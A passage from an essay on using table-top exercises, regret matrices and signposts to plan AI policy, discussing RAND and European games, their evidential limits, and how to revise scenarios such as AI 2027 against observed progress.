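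They also looked for "no-regret" actions that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. By then the attack had already happened, whereas a government deciding in advance also has to consider worlds with no serious attack. In the invented table, hardening has its largest regret in the mildest of those worlds.

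Games like this are good at exposing missing information and missing plans, and they show where experienced people disagree. They can't show how likely a crisis is, because the designers chose it, or whether the players' response would have worked. The scenario is written in advance, so good decisions in the first turn don't prevent the bad news in the second. Smith and colleagues plan to judge which policies are best once they have enough runs of a scenario. More runs will show more reliably what people choose, but the researchers would also need a model of the attack or evidence from real attacks to learn whether those choices work.

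The results also depend on who plays. Of the 50 participants in the four runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations and 17 were current or former officials. Exercises with serving decision-makers are probably a better guide to what a government would do. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three of these, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

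The premise of a game can reappear in its findings. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games about economic disruption caused by AI. Players in nearly every game warned that workers could lose their jobs faster than retraining programmes and unemployment systems could respond. The scenario was about that kind of disruption, so their agreement is little evidence of how likely it is. Their observation about tax is more informative. The US government relies on taxing incomes, so if productivity grows without employment, its revenue falls just as more people need support.

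Adding up the games in RAND's reports as if they were all separate evidence would also be wrong. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* also draws on 26 games, and both reports include the Business and Civil Society scenario during overlapping periods, so some games may well appear in both.

### Whether such exercises improve decisions

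Girven, who works on the RAND games, says their goal is preparedness rather than prediction. This is reasonable but hard to measure. A player who leaves with a list of missing capabilities has learned something, but the government is better prepared only if somebody builds them.

The evidence from AI exercises consists largely of players' comments and organisers' observations. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, an exercise about possible AI futures, over four years. It concludes that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. But a game's rules and facilitators help determine what happens to players who race, so the same conclusion from 43 games is weaker evidence about the world than the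 number of games suggests.

GO-Science reports that departments across the British government have used its earlier scenarios and that they are in regular demand. That shows officials find them useful, which could be because they improve policy or because they make workshops easier to run. While writing a scenario, the AI Futures Project discovered that the US–China agreement it had planned needed technology that didn't exist. The exercise clearly improved that plan, though the plan was part of a story.

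A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign teams of officials to either play a two-hour game or spend two hours reading a briefing with the same facts. Some months later, both groups would respond to a different crisis, and judges who didn't know which teams had played the game would score their plans. This would separate the effect of playing from the effect of learning the facts, though it would not measure performance in a real emergency.

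### Signposts and revision

A policy chosen today may be wrong in two years, so a team needs to decide in advance what would make it change course. It can do this by choosing *signposts*, which are observable events or measurements that show which cell the world is moving towards. RAND's economic report similarly recommends that governments monitor the labour market in real time and authorise emergency spending in advance, to start when job losses cross a set threshold.

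A useful signpost is much more likely in some cells than in others. In the invented example, suppose an event is three times as likely if the world is heading for acceleration without an agreement as it is otherwise. Observing it would raise the probability of that cell from 20% to 43%, which is above the 24% at which hardening becomes the best policy on average but well below the 62% needed for restriction. Weak evidence can justify a precaution when the decision was already close. Here, an event only 1.25 times as likely would be enough to justify hardening, while restriction would need one at least 6.5 times as likely.

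The signpost also has to appear early enough. If hardening the power grid takes three years and the warning comes one year before the attacks, the government should start before it sees the signpost, or at least finish the designs and approve the budget. A lower threshold gives more time but causes more false alarms. The cost of a false alarm is the regret in the milder cells, at most $8 billion for hardening and $17 billion for restriction, so it makes sense to set a much lower threshold for hardening.

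Revising a matrix properly also means checking how accurate the old one was. The AI Futures Project could check its AI 2027 scenario this way because it contained many testable predictions. Early in 2026, the group compared those for 2025 with events and found that, in aggregate, progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

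At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. If the ratio held from the start of 2025, the world would reach the scenario's end-of-2027 state in about August 2029. That date isn't a reliable forecast, because the ratio can change and an aggregate can combine measures that are on schedule with others that have barely moved. The jump in time horizons in early 2026 is a reason to repeat the grading instead of extrapolating from the 2025 result.

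The grading also uncovered an error in the starting point. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025, because METR's study, which found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, had not yet come out. The reader had pointed out that reported speed-ups for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, ranged from 30% to 700%. A quantity this uncertain would make a poor signpost, even though it matters a great deal for how quickly AI research could accelerate.

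A grade for a single storyline mainly measures how closely events followed it. It can't show whether the probabilities behind the storyline were good, because a scenario given a 20% chance should usually not happen. Forecasts with stated probabilities are easier to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, analyses a survey of predictions made in advance. A team with a matrix can score its signposts too, by recording how likely each one is in every cell and calculating a Brier score when its date arrives.

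The team then has to decide which part of the matrix to change. If a signpost expected in one of the cells appears, only the cell probabilities need to change. If hardened systems suffer as much damage as unprotected ones, the policy scores are wrong, even if the probabilities were accurate. And if an important event doesn't fit any cell, the axes need revising, as GO-Science decided when it separated job losses from adoption. Keeping the old version with its date and reasons makes it harder for the team to persuade itself later that it had expected the outcome.
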